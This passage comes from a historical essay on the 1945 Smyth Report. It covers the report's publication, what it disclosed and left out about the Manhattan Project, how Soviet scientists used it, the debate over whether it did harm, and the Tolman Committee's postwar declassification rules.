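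Groves had Smyth copyright the text so that nobody else could, and Smyth paid the $2 fee himself. The copyright notice allowed anyone to reproduce the report in whole or in part. A restrictive licence would have defeated Groves's purpose, because the report could set a limit for the project's former workers only if they could get it.

Commercial publishers did not expect the report to be a bestseller. Editors at McGraw-Hill found it dull and rather technical and suggested a rewrite, but Smyth refused because the censors would have had to review the new text. Datus Smith of Princeton University Press, who had turned down the strange printing job in June, was on a beach holiday on 12 August when he realised that the job must have been the report. He telephoned Smyth and was in Princeton that evening. Smyth's only condition was that he receive no royalties.

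Paper was still scarce, and the press had found only enough for 30,000 copies when it started printing. The printers held the presses for three hours while a second load arrived by rail. The Princeton edition came out on 15 September, and Graham reports that all 60,000 copies sold that day. Princeton sold almost 127,000 in its first eight printings, and the book stayed on The New York Times bestseller list from mid-October until late January. By November a British publisher had reprinted it, according to Science News' *Smyth Report Reprinted by British Publisher* (1945).

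Britain had also prepared an account. Having agreed to publication, it had good reason not to let the Americans tell the whole story. The Directorate of Tube Alloys, Britain's atomic research office, issued a statement on the same Sunday as the American report. The statement appears in HM Treasury's *Statements Relating to the Atomic Bomb* (1945). British officials wrote mainly about work in the United Kingdom and the British share of the joint projects, and intended the statement to be read with the American and Canadian ones. They also described the British contribution to nuclear physics as "outstanding".

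### The foreword and the preface

The report opens with a foreword by Groves, which the Nuclear Museum reproduces in full. Groves told readers that the volume held all the scientific information the government could safely release at that time, and that they should not ask anyone connected with the project for more. He warned that people "disclosing or securing additional information by any means whatsoever without authorization" would face severe penalties under the Espionage Act. The word "securing" extended the threat beyond the project's workers to anyone who got information from them, such as a reporter or a professor.

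Smyth's preface came next and discussed the responsibilities of citizens in a democracy. He returned to the theme in his closing chapter, under the heading "The questions before the people", where he called the future possibilities of nuclear explosives "appalling" (Nuclear Weapon Archive). He also wrote that in a free country "such questions should be debated by the people", and that this was "one reason" for releasing the report (Open Book).

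In Wellerstein's joking summary of the two men's introductions, Smyth tells readers that democracy needs this information, and Groves tells them they will go to jail if they go even slightly beyond it. Groves's threat also created a practical conflict, because Smyth was relying on scientists and engineers to explain the bomb to their fellow citizens. Those who understood it best had worked on the project and were the most exposed to the threat.

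### Physics

The Princeton edition has 226 pages before the appendices, according to the contents list at De Gruyter Brill. The chapters on the wartime laboratories come after almost ninety pages on textbook physics, the history of the committees, and research up to the end of 1941.

Smyth started with fundamentals, such as what isotopes are and how physicists measure their masses. He then wrote that by the summer of 1940 the first researchers urgently needed to know whether any arrangement would sustain a chain reaction, whether anyone could separate uranium-235 on a large scale, and whether the project could get enough material of the required purity. Smyth reported in the rest of the book that the answer to each question was yes.

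The treatment of reactors was quite thorough. Smyth followed one generation of neutrons through a reactor step by step:

- The number of neutrons rises slightly at the start, because some fast neutrons cause extra fissions.
- It falls as uranium-238 captures some of the neutrons while they slow down.
- It falls again as graphite, coolant and impurities absorb others.
- The neutrons that remain enter the uranium, where fission produces a new generation.

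Smyth gave each step a multiplying factor. If the product of the four factors is greater than one, and not too many neutrons escape through the sides, the reaction grows. A physics student would still learn it this way, and the explanation showed scientists outside the project why a reactor needs a moderator, very pure materials and a minimum size.

### Isotope separation

Smyth gave gaseous diffusion fifteen pages and electromagnetic separation nineteen. In gaseous diffusion, lighter molecules pass through a porous barrier slightly faster than heavier ones, so a gas containing uranium becomes a little richer in uranium-235 with each pass. Smyth explained this principle, included some simple calculations, and disclosed that the Americans had made the process work in a factory.

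The chapter has less detail than its length suggests. In a reply to a reader's comment on his article, Wellerstein pointed out that an untrained person might think it was detailed, because Smyth did not indicate what he had left out. He mostly left out practical information. Smyth did not explain how to make the barriers, and much of that information is still classified. He barely hinted that the gas was corrosive enough to ruin an ordinary plant, and did not say how the engineers had dealt with it. The engineers would have had to solve both problems before a single stage could run reliably.

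### Hanford

Wellerstein counts exactly two paragraphs on Hanford, which took about a fifth of the project's resources. That is the length of the section headed "The Hanford Plant", but Smyth also discussed the site elsewhere in the same chapter. He gave its location and said that the construction camp had grown to 60,000 people, making it the fourth largest city in the state. He wrote that the first reactor had started in September 1944, that three were running by the summer of 1945, and that their product was being delivered.

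Smyth even wrote about one of the engineering crises. The uranium in a reactor had to sit inside metal jackets that kept water out and let heat through, and a single leak could shut down the reactor. He remembered being able to judge the state of this "canning" problem by the gloom or joy around the Chicago laboratory. He listed the kinds of solution the engineers had tried and wrote that they had made a final "minor but apparently important modification" in October 1944, but he did not say what it was.

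The report leaves out what happened when the first large reactor started up. Smyth explained in general terms that fission products could absorb neutrons, but he did not say that one of them had nearly stopped Hanford from working. He wrote that there had been "some difficulties", and that "none of the fears" about canning, film in the water tubes or radiation in the chemical plants had proved justified. Each statement may be accurate, but together they would lead a reader to think that the start-up had gone smoothly.

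### Chemistry and metallurgy

Smyth gave chemists more credit in the plutonium chapter than the usual summary of the report suggests. Their job was hard, he explained, because they had to extract a few grams of plutonium at a time from a much larger quantity of uranium mixed with about twenty intensely radioactive elements, working by remote control behind thick walls. They chose the process for Hanford when they had less than a milligram of plutonium to study. "Nevertheless, the separation process worked!" he wrote, using one of the report's few exclamation marks.

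Smyth named the four types of method the chemists had examined and the type they had chosen, but withheld the working details. He referred to the substance that carried the plutonium out of solution only as "a certain compound". Wellerstein says that officials did not declassify some of these chemical processes until the 1960s.

Groves had wanted the metallurgy of plutonium left out, and the published report included almost none of it. Smyth would have had to cut a great deal anyway to save space, since he estimated that a full scientific record of the Chicago laboratory and its associates would take thirty volumes.

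### Los Alamos

The Los Alamos chapter was cut more than any other before publication. Smyth warned at the start that security prevented him from discussing "many of the most important phases of this work". He then described who ran the laboratory and how quickly it had been equipped. He explained general ideas such as critical size, the smallest amount of material that will sustain a chain reaction, and the tamper, a heavy casing that reflects neutrons and holds the bomb together slightly longer. He also mentioned firing one piece of material at another from a gun as the obvious way to assemble a bomb.

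Wellerstein compared this chapter with Smyth's letters about his drafts and with Oppenheimer's corrections. Oppenheimer had told Smyth who first suggested implosion, who had improved the idea, and how it became the laboratory's top priority at the end of 1943. The published report included none of this. Oppenheimer had also argued over single words, preferring "surprise" to "setback" in one place. Wellerstein concludes that the report leaves out more than it includes.

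Wellerstein overstates the cuts in two places. He writes that the published chapter contains no critical comments on the site, but Smyth still told readers that Los Alamos had started with "no laboratory, no library, no shop, no adequate power plant", and could be reached only by a winding mountain road. Smyth kept the complaint as a tribute to the people who had coped with these conditions. Wellerstein also says that the story more or less stops in April 1943, which is true of bomb design, but Smyth described later physics, including measurements and calculations that the laboratory had checked by the summer of 1945.

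The coverage in the second half of the chapter is uneven. Smyth spent twenty-four paragraphs on the two main physics divisions, theoretical and experimental, and one on chemistry and metallurgy. The Ordnance, Explosives and Bomb Physics divisions shared a single paragraph, in which he wrote that he could not discuss their work. According to Wellerstein, the explicitly physics divisions had about 20% of the laboratory's staff in August 1944, while chemistry had 22% and engineering and ordnance 28%. The laboratory reorganised after that date, so the figures do not match Smyth's list of divisions exactly, but the reorganisation cannot explain such a large imbalance.

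Readers guessed at what the report left out. Time's *Atomic Age*, published that August, said that Smyth's description of the bomb was incomplete "for obvious reasons" and repeated his hints about critical size and the tamper. Because a tamper had to be heavy, the magazine suggested it might be made of gold from Fort Knox.

### Why so much physics?

Rebecca Press Schwartz wrote the first serious study of the report as a doctoral dissertation at Princeton in 2008. Wellerstein quotes her explanation of why the report emphasized physics. Smyth was a physicist and had his own sense of which science was interesting, and officials judged that basic physics was less likely to reveal critical secrets than chemistry or engineering. She argued that this emphasis has shaped histories of the bomb ever since, so that people think of Oppenheimer and Fermi but not of the chemists and metallurgists.

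Plenty of written evidence supports the security explanation, both in the instructions Smyth passed on to Oppenheimer in April 1945 and in the three-part release test.

Professional interest is harder to document, since a physicist who takes it for granted that physics is central has no reason to say so in a memo. Wellerstein nevertheless thinks that historians have underrated it. Physicists started the project and held most of its senior scientific posts, and they believed that fission was what set this weapon apart. Wellerstein has some sympathy with them, pointing out that a B-29 bomber also needed many kinds of expertise, but nobody could have built one without specialists in aerodynamics.

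Omissions that secrecy does not explain help to separate its effect from that of Smyth's own interests. Smyth declared the construction of the Hanford plant "beyond the scope of this report" and hoped that someone would publish the full story one day. Parts of that story were sensitive, but a long account of how builders put up a city in the desert would not have helped a rival. He seems to have thought that it belonged in another book. His drafts of the Los Alamos chapter, by contrast, did cover ordnance, metallurgy and more of the chemistry, and officials made him take them out. Security therefore explains most of the imbalance in that chapter, while Smyth's own interests probably explain more of it elsewhere.

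In the Princeton edition, which ORAU (Oak Ridge Associated Universities) has put online, Smyth warned that it would be "futile" to rank the laboratories' contributions and that readers should not judge a group's importance by the space he gave it. The chemists and metallurgists were still dissatisfied and sent him angry letters for years.

Canales rejects both of Schwartz's causes in favour of her theory about chemical weapons. She points out that Smyth and Conant had both worked on chemical warfare during the First World War, that people on the project had discussed radioactive poisons, and that some of the Chicago scientists feared the public would connect the bomb with prohibited weapons. But as Wellerstein replies, none of this evidence is about the writing of the report.

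The closest thing to support for Canales's theory is a passage that the War Department added to the Los Alamos chapter when it released the report. According to the passage, a bomb exploding high in the air sent nearly all its radioactive products upwards, to be "dispersed harmlessly over a wide area". Wellerstein takes this as a reply to the newspaper story of 8 August, which seems right. The addition shows that officials were worried about radiation by the time of the release. But Smyth had already finished the text by then, and the addition did not make the report more about physics or less about chemistry. Schwartz's two causes also already account for everything her theory would explain.

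Readers of the book could hardly have missed that it withheld information. Smyth wrote in the preface that secrecy had affected both the contents and the emphasis, and that he had left out "many interesting developments". He repeated the warning at the start of the Los Alamos chapter and again near its end, and Time reported it to a mass audience within weeks of Hiroshima. This counts against Graham's claim that few readers, if any, noticed the omissions, and her account of a misinformation campaign depends partly on that claim.

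A milder version of Graham's charge is fair. Smyth was open about what he left out about Los Alamos, where everyone expected gaps, but much less so in the diffusion chapter and in his cheerful account of Hanford's first months. A reader of those sections could conclude that the Americans had built their plants by applying well-known physics and working hard. Some of the report's true statements were misleading. The documents indicate that it was censored and that Smyth favoured his own subject, but not that anyone planned to deceive the public with a false history.

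## 1945 to 1952: Soviet use of the report and the dispute over its harm

Soviet physicists began studying the Smyth Report soon after the Army released it. Yuri Smirnov, a veteran of the Soviet weapons programme, wrote in the bulletin of the Cold War International History Project (1994) that Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet project, and his staff received it immediately. A Russian translation was ready for publication by 10 November 1945 and in type by the middle of the month. The State Railway Transportation Publishing House issued it in Moscow on 30 January 1946, printing some 30,000 copies, many of which went to the scientists and engineers working on the Soviet bomb.

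Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn recalled in *The Gulag Archipelago* that he had a copy of the Smyth Report for two nights in a labour camp, and later lectured on it from memory to about ten fellow prisoners in a Moscow jail, using an empty cigarette packet as a blackboard. Historians treat his memoir with some caution, but the print run was large enough to make the story plausible.

The Soviets learned from the report how large a successful programme had to be and what general direction it should take, according to *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race* (Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, 2011), a symposium on Michael Gordin's history *Red Cloud at Dawn*. David Holloway, whose *Stalin and the Bomb* is the standard history of the Soviet project, records several occasions when Soviet scientists ran into a problem and consulted the report to see how the Americans had dealt with it.

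The bombing of Japan, not the Smyth Report, prompted the Soviet crash programme. Stalin put the whole bomb effort under a nine-member Special Committee on 20 August 1945, according to the Wilson Center, eight days after American newspapers printed Smyth's account. An account of Holloway's book by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) describes how scarce money and materials suddenly became available to Kurchatov. "Ask for whatever you like," Stalin told him. Lavrentii Beria, the chief of the secret police, headed the committee and also received the spies' reports.

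### The missing sentence

The lithoprint edition contained a paragraph on how the uranium in a reactor, or "pile", changes as the reactor runs, including the poisoning caused by some fission products. Smyth wrote that one such effect, which nobody had foreseen, "very nearly prevents operation of the Hanford piles". He promised to say more later in the report but never did. Groves had considered the item borderline before publication, and he had the sentence cut from the Princeton edition but kept the general explanation of poisoning.

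In September 1948 Arnold Kramish, an American physicist, reported on the Russian translation in a letter to H. A. Fidler. The translators gave the Princeton edition as their main source, and their text showed that they had used it. But the Russian text also included, word for word, the sentence missing from the Princeton edition. Kramish concluded that at least one Soviet technical expert had studied the report in great detail. He wrote that Americans could no longer hope that the Soviets had overlooked its small indiscretions, and that the information about Hanford "most certainly has been compromised".

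Cutting a sentence after publication draws attention to it. In the lithoprint edition, the remark about Hanford was one sentence among thousands, and readers had no reason to think it worried the censors more than the rest. Once a later edition left it out, anyone with both could list the differences. Most were trivial, such as full names in place of initials, so a missing technical statement stood out. Editors usually correct mistakes rather than delete them, so a reader who saw that a true statement had been removed could infer that somebody probably regretted publishing it.

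Groves removed the sentence from one American edition, but this could have protected the secret only if the Soviets had no other version of the text, and the Army had already given the lithoprint edition to the press. A reader who compared his own copies also found the sentence in the British edition of 1945 and in a reprint of the US Government Printing Office edition from 1947, two years after the cut.

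These other printings make Kramish's finding harder to interpret. He proved that the Soviets had the sentence, but not that they had noticed its removal. The translators may have started from the lithoprint text in August or September and later revised it to match the Princeton edition without noticing the cut. They may also have had a British copy. Kramish's explanation is still more likely, because he found other signs that the translators had compared several editions closely.

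Soviet physicists were interested in the subject by November 1945, when Beria sent the physicist Yakov Terletsky to Copenhagen to question Niels Bohr. Kurchatov and other scientists wrote the questions in advance, and the Cold War International History Project published a translation of the Soviet record. In question 15, Terletsky asked whether a reactor slows down as "slag" from fission builds up in it. Bohr replied that waste did build up, but that as far as he knew the Americans removed it only when they changed the uranium rods. He did not mention the trouble at Hanford. The question may have come from the deleted sentence, but a good reactor physicist could also have thought of it after reading the paragraph that Princeton left in.

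The sentence was a warning that poisoning could be severe enough to threaten a full-sized plant. Smyth did not identify the fission product responsible or explain what the engineers had done about it, so Soviet physicists still had to work out both.

American silence about fission had already given Soviet scientists a clue to the bomb project. Ethan Pollock, a historian of Russia who took part in the symposium on Gordin's book, retells the story of Georgii Flerov, a young physicist who published a paper in an American journal while American physicists were withholding their own work on fission. The editors accepted it because they feared that a refusal would show they were hiding something. Flerov noticed that nobody in the United States responded to his paper. "The stamp of silence has been laid on this question," he wrote to a colleague, and he took the silence as evidence of a secret project.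 He eventually wrote to Stalin. The physicists' voluntary censorship of 1940 kept useful measurements out of print, but it also helped Flerov work out that the Americans were building a bomb.

Groves faced the same difficulty during the war, when Kurchatov asked the United States for eight tons each of uranium oxide and uranium salts under the Lend-Lease aid programme. Sending the uranium would help a Soviet bomb project, but refusing might reveal the American one. Groves compromised by sending a thousand pounds of salts and two pounds of metal. According to Pollock, the shipment helped Kurchatov with his experiments and did not keep the Manhattan Project secret from Stalin, who already knew about it.

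### The charge of harm

Critics of the report focused more on its overall picture than on details like the Hanford sentence. Groves had kept the details secret but let Smyth publish the outline because he thought outsiders could soon reconstruct it from newspapers. His critics argued that the outline was more important to protect, since a country that knew which approach to take would discover the details as it worked, while one that didn't might spend years on the wrong approach.

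Szilard, who had wanted secrecy from the start, used the same image when he complained that the report "clearly indicates the road" that other countries would need to take. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a chemist who helped found the French nuclear programme, later made the argument in more detail. He called the report invaluable to any country starting atomic work, even if it gave only basic principles, because nothing matters more in a large field of research than "knowing in advance which lines of approach can or cannot lead to success".

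In the chapters on isotope separation, Smyth told readers that three methods had separated uranium isotopes on a large scale, and that the plants using them were "the only isotope-separation plants that have turned out to be of major importance". He also reported that the Americans had taken a fourth method, the centrifuge, no further than a pilot plant. Another government could have saved a good deal of money by using this list. But the list reflected American engineering in 1945 and understated the potential of the centrifuge. A country that followed it too closely would have neglected the best method, which later became the standard way to enrich uranium.

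Politicians and officials judged the report more harshly. In 1947 Lewis Strauss, a member of the new Atomic Energy Commission, called its publication "a serious breach of security". Late in 1952 President-elect Dwight Eisenhower said that the report had given away too much, including the exact locations of the plants that made fissile material.

Eisenhower chose a poor example. The government had named the production sites in press statements on the day Hiroshima was bombed, nearly a week before the report came out, and plants of that size would have been hard to hide in peacetime. Strauss had a better case, given the evidence he had. In 1947 American officials did not yet know that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had been sending the Soviets far more sensitive material than anything Smyth printed. After Fuchs confessed in 1950, it was much harder to treat the report as the main leak.

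In *Declassifying Classified Information*, Quist writes that the report contained information very helpful to other nations that wanted nuclear weapons, but that the project's leaders published it because they judged that the benefits outweighed the harm.

Some of them may also have thought publication would do little harm. Kruglov, in *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, takes the publication as a sign that American officials were sure the Soviet Union could not build a bomb in less than ten years, because its industry was too weak. This fits Groves, who in the autumn of 1945 gave estimates of ten years, five to twenty years, and fifteen to twenty years, with twenty the most likely. Gordin explains in the symposium that Groves, an engineer, thought pure science mattered little next to advanced engineering. Someone with that view would see little risk in releasing a book full of physics.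 But Kruglov's explanation does not fit Stimson, who had worried for days about what the Soviets might learn.

### What the report prevented

Goldschmidt still thought publication was wise on balance. He believed that if the government had said nothing, the public would have been eager for information and leaks would have followed. Groves had used the same argument to persuade Chadwick.

This is hard to test because nobody can count the leaks that did not happen. The questioning of Bohr comes closest to a test. He had attended theoretical discussions central to the project, and a foreign government was asking him prepared questions about it. Smirnov compared Bohr's recorded answers with the Smyth Report and found that they hardly went beyond it. Bohr also gave Terletsky a copy of the report.

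Smirnov found one technical point on which Bohr was slightly more precise than Smyth. Bohr said that each fission releases more than two neutrons, while Smyth had put the number between one and three. The exact figure stayed secret in the United States until 1950, although physicists had published a close estimate before the war. Bohr had lectured in Copenhagen that October, and one newspaper ran the headline "Professor Bohr reveals the secret of the atomic bomb". The US government had already published much of the "secret" by then, so Bohr could discuss that part without revealing anything new.

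The report was probably not the only reason for Bohr's discretion. He knew that powerful people distrusted him, and he warned Danish, British and American intelligence about the meeting beforehand. He also told his visitors that he had never seen any of the plants. The Soviet record is imperfect because Terletsky and an interpreter reconstructed the answers from memory. Even so, the episode went much as Groves had hoped, since the report gave a scientist under pressure to talk enough approved material that he did not have to refuse every question.

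### Spies, physicists and the book

Soviet espionage is the strongest evidence against the charge that the Smyth Report did harm. According to Physics Today, in 1941 Soviet agents obtained the MAUD report, in which British scientists judged an atomic bomb feasible. By mid-1943, Kurchatov was reporting on 237 intelligence documents about plutonium and enriched uranium. Fuchs passed information from Los Alamos, and later from the British laboratory at Harwell, until 1948. Holloway writes in *Stalin and the Bomb* that Soviet intelligence had "a clear general picture" of the American project by the start of 1945. Smyth's critics accused him of giving away this general picture, but Kurchatov had it at least seven months before the report appeared.

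The Soviet Union had good physicists who had started early. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) describes how Yulii Khariton and Yakov Zel'dovich worked out the conditions for a chain reaction in 1940. That year, Kurchatov told a conference that there were two possible routes, using either ordinary uranium with heavy water or enriched uranium. Time's *Science* section reported that a later Rand Corporation study by Kramish and Melville Ruggles, based mostly on open sources, concluded that the Soviets were "far from starting ... at scratch in 1945".

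Soviet physicists understood the theory well, but their wartime effort was tiny. Kurchatov's laboratory had 100 people in 1944, including support staff, and according to a review in The New York Review of Books, it could not get enough uranium for a graphite reactor like the one Fermi had started in Chicago in 1942.

The table sorts what the Soviet project knew by source, using the four layers of knowledge described earlier.

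| Layer | Own work | Spies | Smyth Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a bomb is possible | Chain-reaction calculations by 1940 | British judgement that it was feasible, 1941 | Nothing beyond what Hiroshima had shown |
| Which routes work | Candidate routes identified in 1940 | General picture by early 1945 | Official confirmation, with the scale of each effort |
| Technical details | Measurements, and checks on stolen data | Extensive, including a description of the plutonium bomb | Few, the Hanford sentence among them |
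| Skill and materials | Almost all of it, with help from German specialists | Very little | Very little |

Spies helped the Soviet project most with the bomb itself. Holloway wrote in the bulletin that Kurchatov and Khariton based the first Soviet design on a report that used Fuchs's information to describe in detail the device tested in New Mexico in July 1945. Smyth's rules had kept all such material out of his book. Khariton said that intelligence had saved the Soviet researchers time.

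The report was still useful for checking stolen documents. Intelligence officers always had to consider that the Americans might have planted false information, and Beria had separate teams check the spies' material. The report gave them another check, because it was an official account published for American readers and was consistent with the existence of two working bombs. The first question on Terletsky's list was how the Americans had obtained uranium-235 in quantity and which method now looked best. Smyth had already covered the first half, and the Russian translation was ready for the press. Kurchatov nevertheless noted afterwards that Bohr had given a "categorical" answer about the methods. Smirnov thinks this was mainly politeness towards Beria, who had organised the mission, but Kurchatov may also have valued another confirmation.

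Many more people could also read the Smyth Report. Only Beria and Kurchatov saw all the intelligence, and Kurchatov needed permission to show documents even to his deputies. An engineer designing pumps or purifying graphite in a Soviet factory would never have seen a report from Fuchs but could own a copy of Smyth. Smyth's book probably helped the Soviet project most by giving thousands of people who worked in separate compartments a shared outline of what they were building, which Groves had denied his own workers.

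### How much time did it save?

Historians have not quantified how much the report sped up the Soviet bomb. Barton Bernstein, who contributed to the same symposium as Schweber and colleagues, writes that this "still seems rather unclear" because so much of the Soviet work remains secret. Gordin declines on principle to speculate about how events might have gone differently. Holloway warned in 1994 that the most important Soviet archives were still closed, but he later said in an interview for the Nuclear Museum that records released after his book would not change "the fundamental story".

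The surviving evidence is also skewed, because for decades Soviet memoirists could not write about espionage. Holloway cites an early biography that attributed decisions to Kurchatov's remarkable scientific intuition when he had based them on detailed intelligence about the American project. A published American book was much safer to acknowledge than a spy, so some memoirs may give Smyth credit that belongs to Fuchs. More recent writers have loyalties of their own. In 1994 the Russian foreign intelligence service said that espionage had played "only a subsidiary role", while Kovalchuk and colleagues, who work at the institute Kurchatov founded, emphasise its scientists. Zhang (2023), in *The role of intelligence in the creation of the first samples*, gives equal weight to domestic effort and foreign experience, and says the latter came mainly from intelligence reports.

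The American experts who considered the question in 1946 thought that a rival might gain about a year at most from being told the theory. The Soviet Union must have gained less than that from the Smyth Report, since it already had most of the information in it. The Soviet project was also held up mainly by a lack of uranium and factories, not a lack of information. Kurchatov's team began constructing the building for its first experimental reactor early in 1946 and started the reactor that December. Holloway, in a review of *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, writes that the larger plants were still difficult to start up even with all the stolen and published information. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949. The report may well have saved some weeks or months by sparing engineers a few mistakes, but it is hard to see how it could have saved years.

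### Countries without spies

The American argument about the report's harm was mostly about the Soviet Union, which needed the report least because it had agents at Los Alamos. A government without such agents stood to learn much more. For the price of a book, it could find out which routes had worked, how large the plants had to be and roughly how the effort was organised.

Several governments and publishers valued the report enough to translate it. The LinguaHiroshima catalogue lists 13 translations, and other counts give more than 40 languages. The ordnance school of the Nationalist government's military ministry published one Chinese translation in Chongqing, presumably for military purposes.

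However, the report was of limited use to a country without the means to apply it. By the end of 1952 only two more countries had tested atomic bombs, the Soviet Union, which had its spies, and Britain, which had been a partner in the wartime project. France followed in 1960 with the help of people like Goldschmidt, who had worked in the Anglo-Canadian part of the project and so knew more than the report disclosed. China tested its first bomb in 1964, under a different government and after years of Soviet assistance. No country is known to have built a bomb from the Smyth Report and its own resources alone. These dates do not establish whether the report shortened the later programmes, though it more plausibly saved France and China a year or so than the Soviet Union.

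## 1945 to 1947: the Tolman Committee and the first permanent system

While critics argued over the Smyth Report's disclosures, Groves needed a policy for the information it had left out. According to OSTI, Manhattan Project scientists wanted more freedom to publish and do research, and the project's contractors were pressing the Army to declassify their wartime reports. John Manley, a Los Alamos physicist who later reviewed papers for release, wrote in Physics Today in November 1950 that limiting everyone to the contents of the Smyth Report would have been neither desirable nor feasible. Leaving a useful laboratory instrument out of the report for lack of space, for example, did not make it more dangerous to disclose.

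Groves had expected Congress to settle the matter by passing the May-Johnson bill, which military lawyers had drafted in the last weeks of the war with help from Bush and Conant. Wellerstein (2013), in *Liminal 1946*, describes how the bill lost support in the autumn of 1945. Project scientists who were unhappy with the Army lobbied against it, a first-term senator named Brien McMahon took up atomic energy as his issue, and by the end of the year Truman had stopped backing it. Once Groves saw that a law would be late, he asked Oppenheimer for an interim system. His request led to the Tolman Committee, and officials were still using most of its policy in 1950.

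### Seven scientists

Groves appointed the Committee on Declassification on 2 November 1945. Tolman chaired it, and the other members were Compton, Lawrence, Oppenheimer, Harold Urey, Frank Spedding and Robert Bacher. Urey had run most of the isotope separation research, Spedding had led the work on uranium metal, and Bacher was a weapons physicist. Lieutenant Colonel John Ruhoff was the non-voting secretary.

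OSTI lists Ruhoff as a member and omits Compton. This report uses Manley's list, which is more reliable because Manley worked in the system from the start and Compton's name is on the committee's report. Quist notes that Compton missed the first meeting, in Pasadena on 13 and 14 November, which may explain why OSTI omits him. Ruhoff was an Army officer who, according to a biographical note in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, headed the group handling declassification.

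The committee sent Groves its first report on 17 November. Wellerstein dates it 11 November in his collection of documents, but that was two days before the members first met. They finished a second report on 20 January 1946, after hearing from 12 of the project's contractors. OSTI dates it to February, perhaps because a press release about the recommendations came out on the 4th. The committee finished a third report on 21 June.

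Quist doubts that any later classification committee has had as much expertise as this one, and three of its members had Nobel Prizes. But all seven were scientists from the project. Much of their advice would depend on the likelihood of war, and they knew no more about that than other well-informed people.

### Ten years or twenty

Groves asked what the Army should declassify, what it might share only with qualified outsiders, and what detailed rules should govern each. The members began by considering long-term American security, and did not believe that concealing scientific information could contribute to it. They had "no doubt" that in two decades the country would be strongest if science developed completely freely and openly.

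They conceded that there were probably good reasons to closely control much scientific information if war was likely within five or ten years. But they thought this control "would weaken us disastrously for the future", perhaps twenty years later.

A country about to fight depends mostly on what it already knows, so it can gain by hiding that knowledge from an enemy. Over twenty years, how fast it learns matters more, and secrecy also slows its own scientists, who cannot check or build on work they have not seen. Manley thought the committee had learned this from the war, when its members worked under "terrific pressure" to fill gaps in their knowledge even though American science had been strong in 1939.

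The argument is persuasive about the direction of the effect, but the committee did not estimate its size. Both cases could also hold at once, since war could be likely within ten years and the country could still need its science in twenty. The members gave no method for weighing one danger against the other. They left that to judgement and listed the factors to consider.

### Reasons for and against release

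Eight considerations counted in favour of releasing a piece of information:

1. It would advance general science.
2. It would advance the non-military side of nuclear science.
3. It would advance the military side of nuclear science.
4. It would advance general technology.
5. It would advance the non-military side of nuclear technology.
6. It would advance the military side of nuclear technology.
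7. People outside the project already substantially knew it.
8. Outsiders could readily obtain it by theory or minor experiments.

Three counted against. Disclosure might jeopardise American military security, weaken the American position in international discussions, or jeopardise the government's patents.

The committee gave military progress as a reason to publish, meaning American progress. Weapons research would also go faster if more people could read and criticise the science behind it. The last two reasons for release resemble parts of the three-part release test, but they replace the imaginary group of 15 with "minor experimentation", a phrase that was easier to apply but much vaguer.

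The committee considered one more reason for release, that the information could not be kept secret anyway, and decided it was not a proper criterion. Quist does not say why. The members may have thought that items 7 and 8 already covered facts outsiders knew or could easily find, and that a reviewer could justify almost any release by predicting a leak. They also rejected a fourth reason against release, that disclosure would not give fair credit to different workers, a concern unrelated to whether a fact is dangerous.

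None of the criteria had a fixed weight. The committee expected their relative importance to change as reviewers gained experience, as general knowledge and the state of the art advanced, and as the international situation and government policy developed.

### The three Tolman classes

To make the criteria easier to apply, the committee divided the project's work into six areas, listed the topics in each, and assigned every topic to one of three classes. Class I was for topics where the arguments for release were clearly stronger, Class II for those where the two sides were fairly close, and Class III for those where the arguments against release were clearly stronger.

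| Class | Kind of information | Condition for release | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Basic science with little direct application to weapons or to making their materials | None; release immediately | Medical research; general laboratory instruments |
| II | Science or technology of great value to research or peaceful uses, but with a direct bearing on production or weapons | The date depends on how probable and how near war seems | Theory and operation of production units |
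| III | Information of immediate military use, mostly with little value to science or peacetime industry | A real reduction in the threat of atomic warfare | Weapon design; stockpiles |

The committee put some subjects in Class III because it wanted the President and Congress to decide what to disclose about military policy. One was the number of bombs in the American stockpile, from which a rival would learn no physics.

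Class I was fairly broad. It included elementary reactor theory, which the committee hoped would help people understand chain reactions and perhaps build small reactors. The committee also named about a dozen "classified substances", most of them heavy elements, and put most of their chemistry and metallurgy in Class I. Only months earlier, Groves had kept the metallurgy of plutonium out of the Smyth Report.

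Reviewers went on arguing about plutonium. Manley reports that some saw no point in publishing facts about it because outsiders had no plutonium to use them on. Others replied that facts about one element could help a scientist understand many more.

Under the three-part release test, a censor either passed a statement or cut it, and the test set no later date or event for releasing what was cut. The committee turned some of these refusals into postponements. A reviewer could properly withhold a Class II fact one year and release it in a later year because war had become less likely, even if nobody had learned anything more about the fact. Wellerstein describes the change as a recognition that danger "came in shades of gray rather than pure black and white."

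The conditions were loose. Project officials could handle Classes I and II, but Class III had to involve other parts of the government, and the committee did not explain how they would take part. Five years later, Manley wrote that the procedure "even today remains obscure". When McMahon proposed discussing whether to publish the size of the stockpile, the President quickly ended the matter with a remark.

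Officials could also release a Class III secret without waiting for the threat to fall. In a reply to a reader, Wellerstein gives the example of implosion, which officials had treated as a secret to keep indefinitely. In 1951, during the Korean War, the government declassified it to use as evidence against Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, who were on trial for passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union.

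### How a document got out

The committee also designed a procedure, although Groves had not specifically asked for one. He approved the recommendations on 12 March 1946, and Truman and the Secretary of War, Robert Patterson, agreed to them. The Army's declassification office opened at Oak Ridge in April. As Quist describes the process, a technical report went through these steps:

1. The director of the organisation responsible for the report checked it against a classification guide, a list of which topics were secret and which were not. The director also made sure that publication would not harm the government's patent position.
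2. A Responsible Reviewer, a scientist who knew the field, made a separate and more detailed check. The committee intended this person to have the main responsibility for the recommendation.
3. If the director and the reviewer disagreed, a Senior Responsible Reviewer made the final decision.
4. If they agreed, the director sent a recommendation to the District Declassification Officer at Oak Ridge, who decided whether to release the report.

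This was safer than the review of the Smyth Report, because two people now had to judge each technical document separately. Correspondence and other non-technical papers went through a simpler process, in which an officer and technically trained assistants took the place of the Responsible Reviewer.

The declassification office had a duty to release information as well as to guard it. The committee wanted it to ensure that suitable material in all fields came out "as expeditiously and completely as possible". In January 1946 the members added that the office should require directors to submit valuable material instead of waiting for them to volunteer it. They also gave papers meant for publication or industrial use priority over miscellaneous old files.

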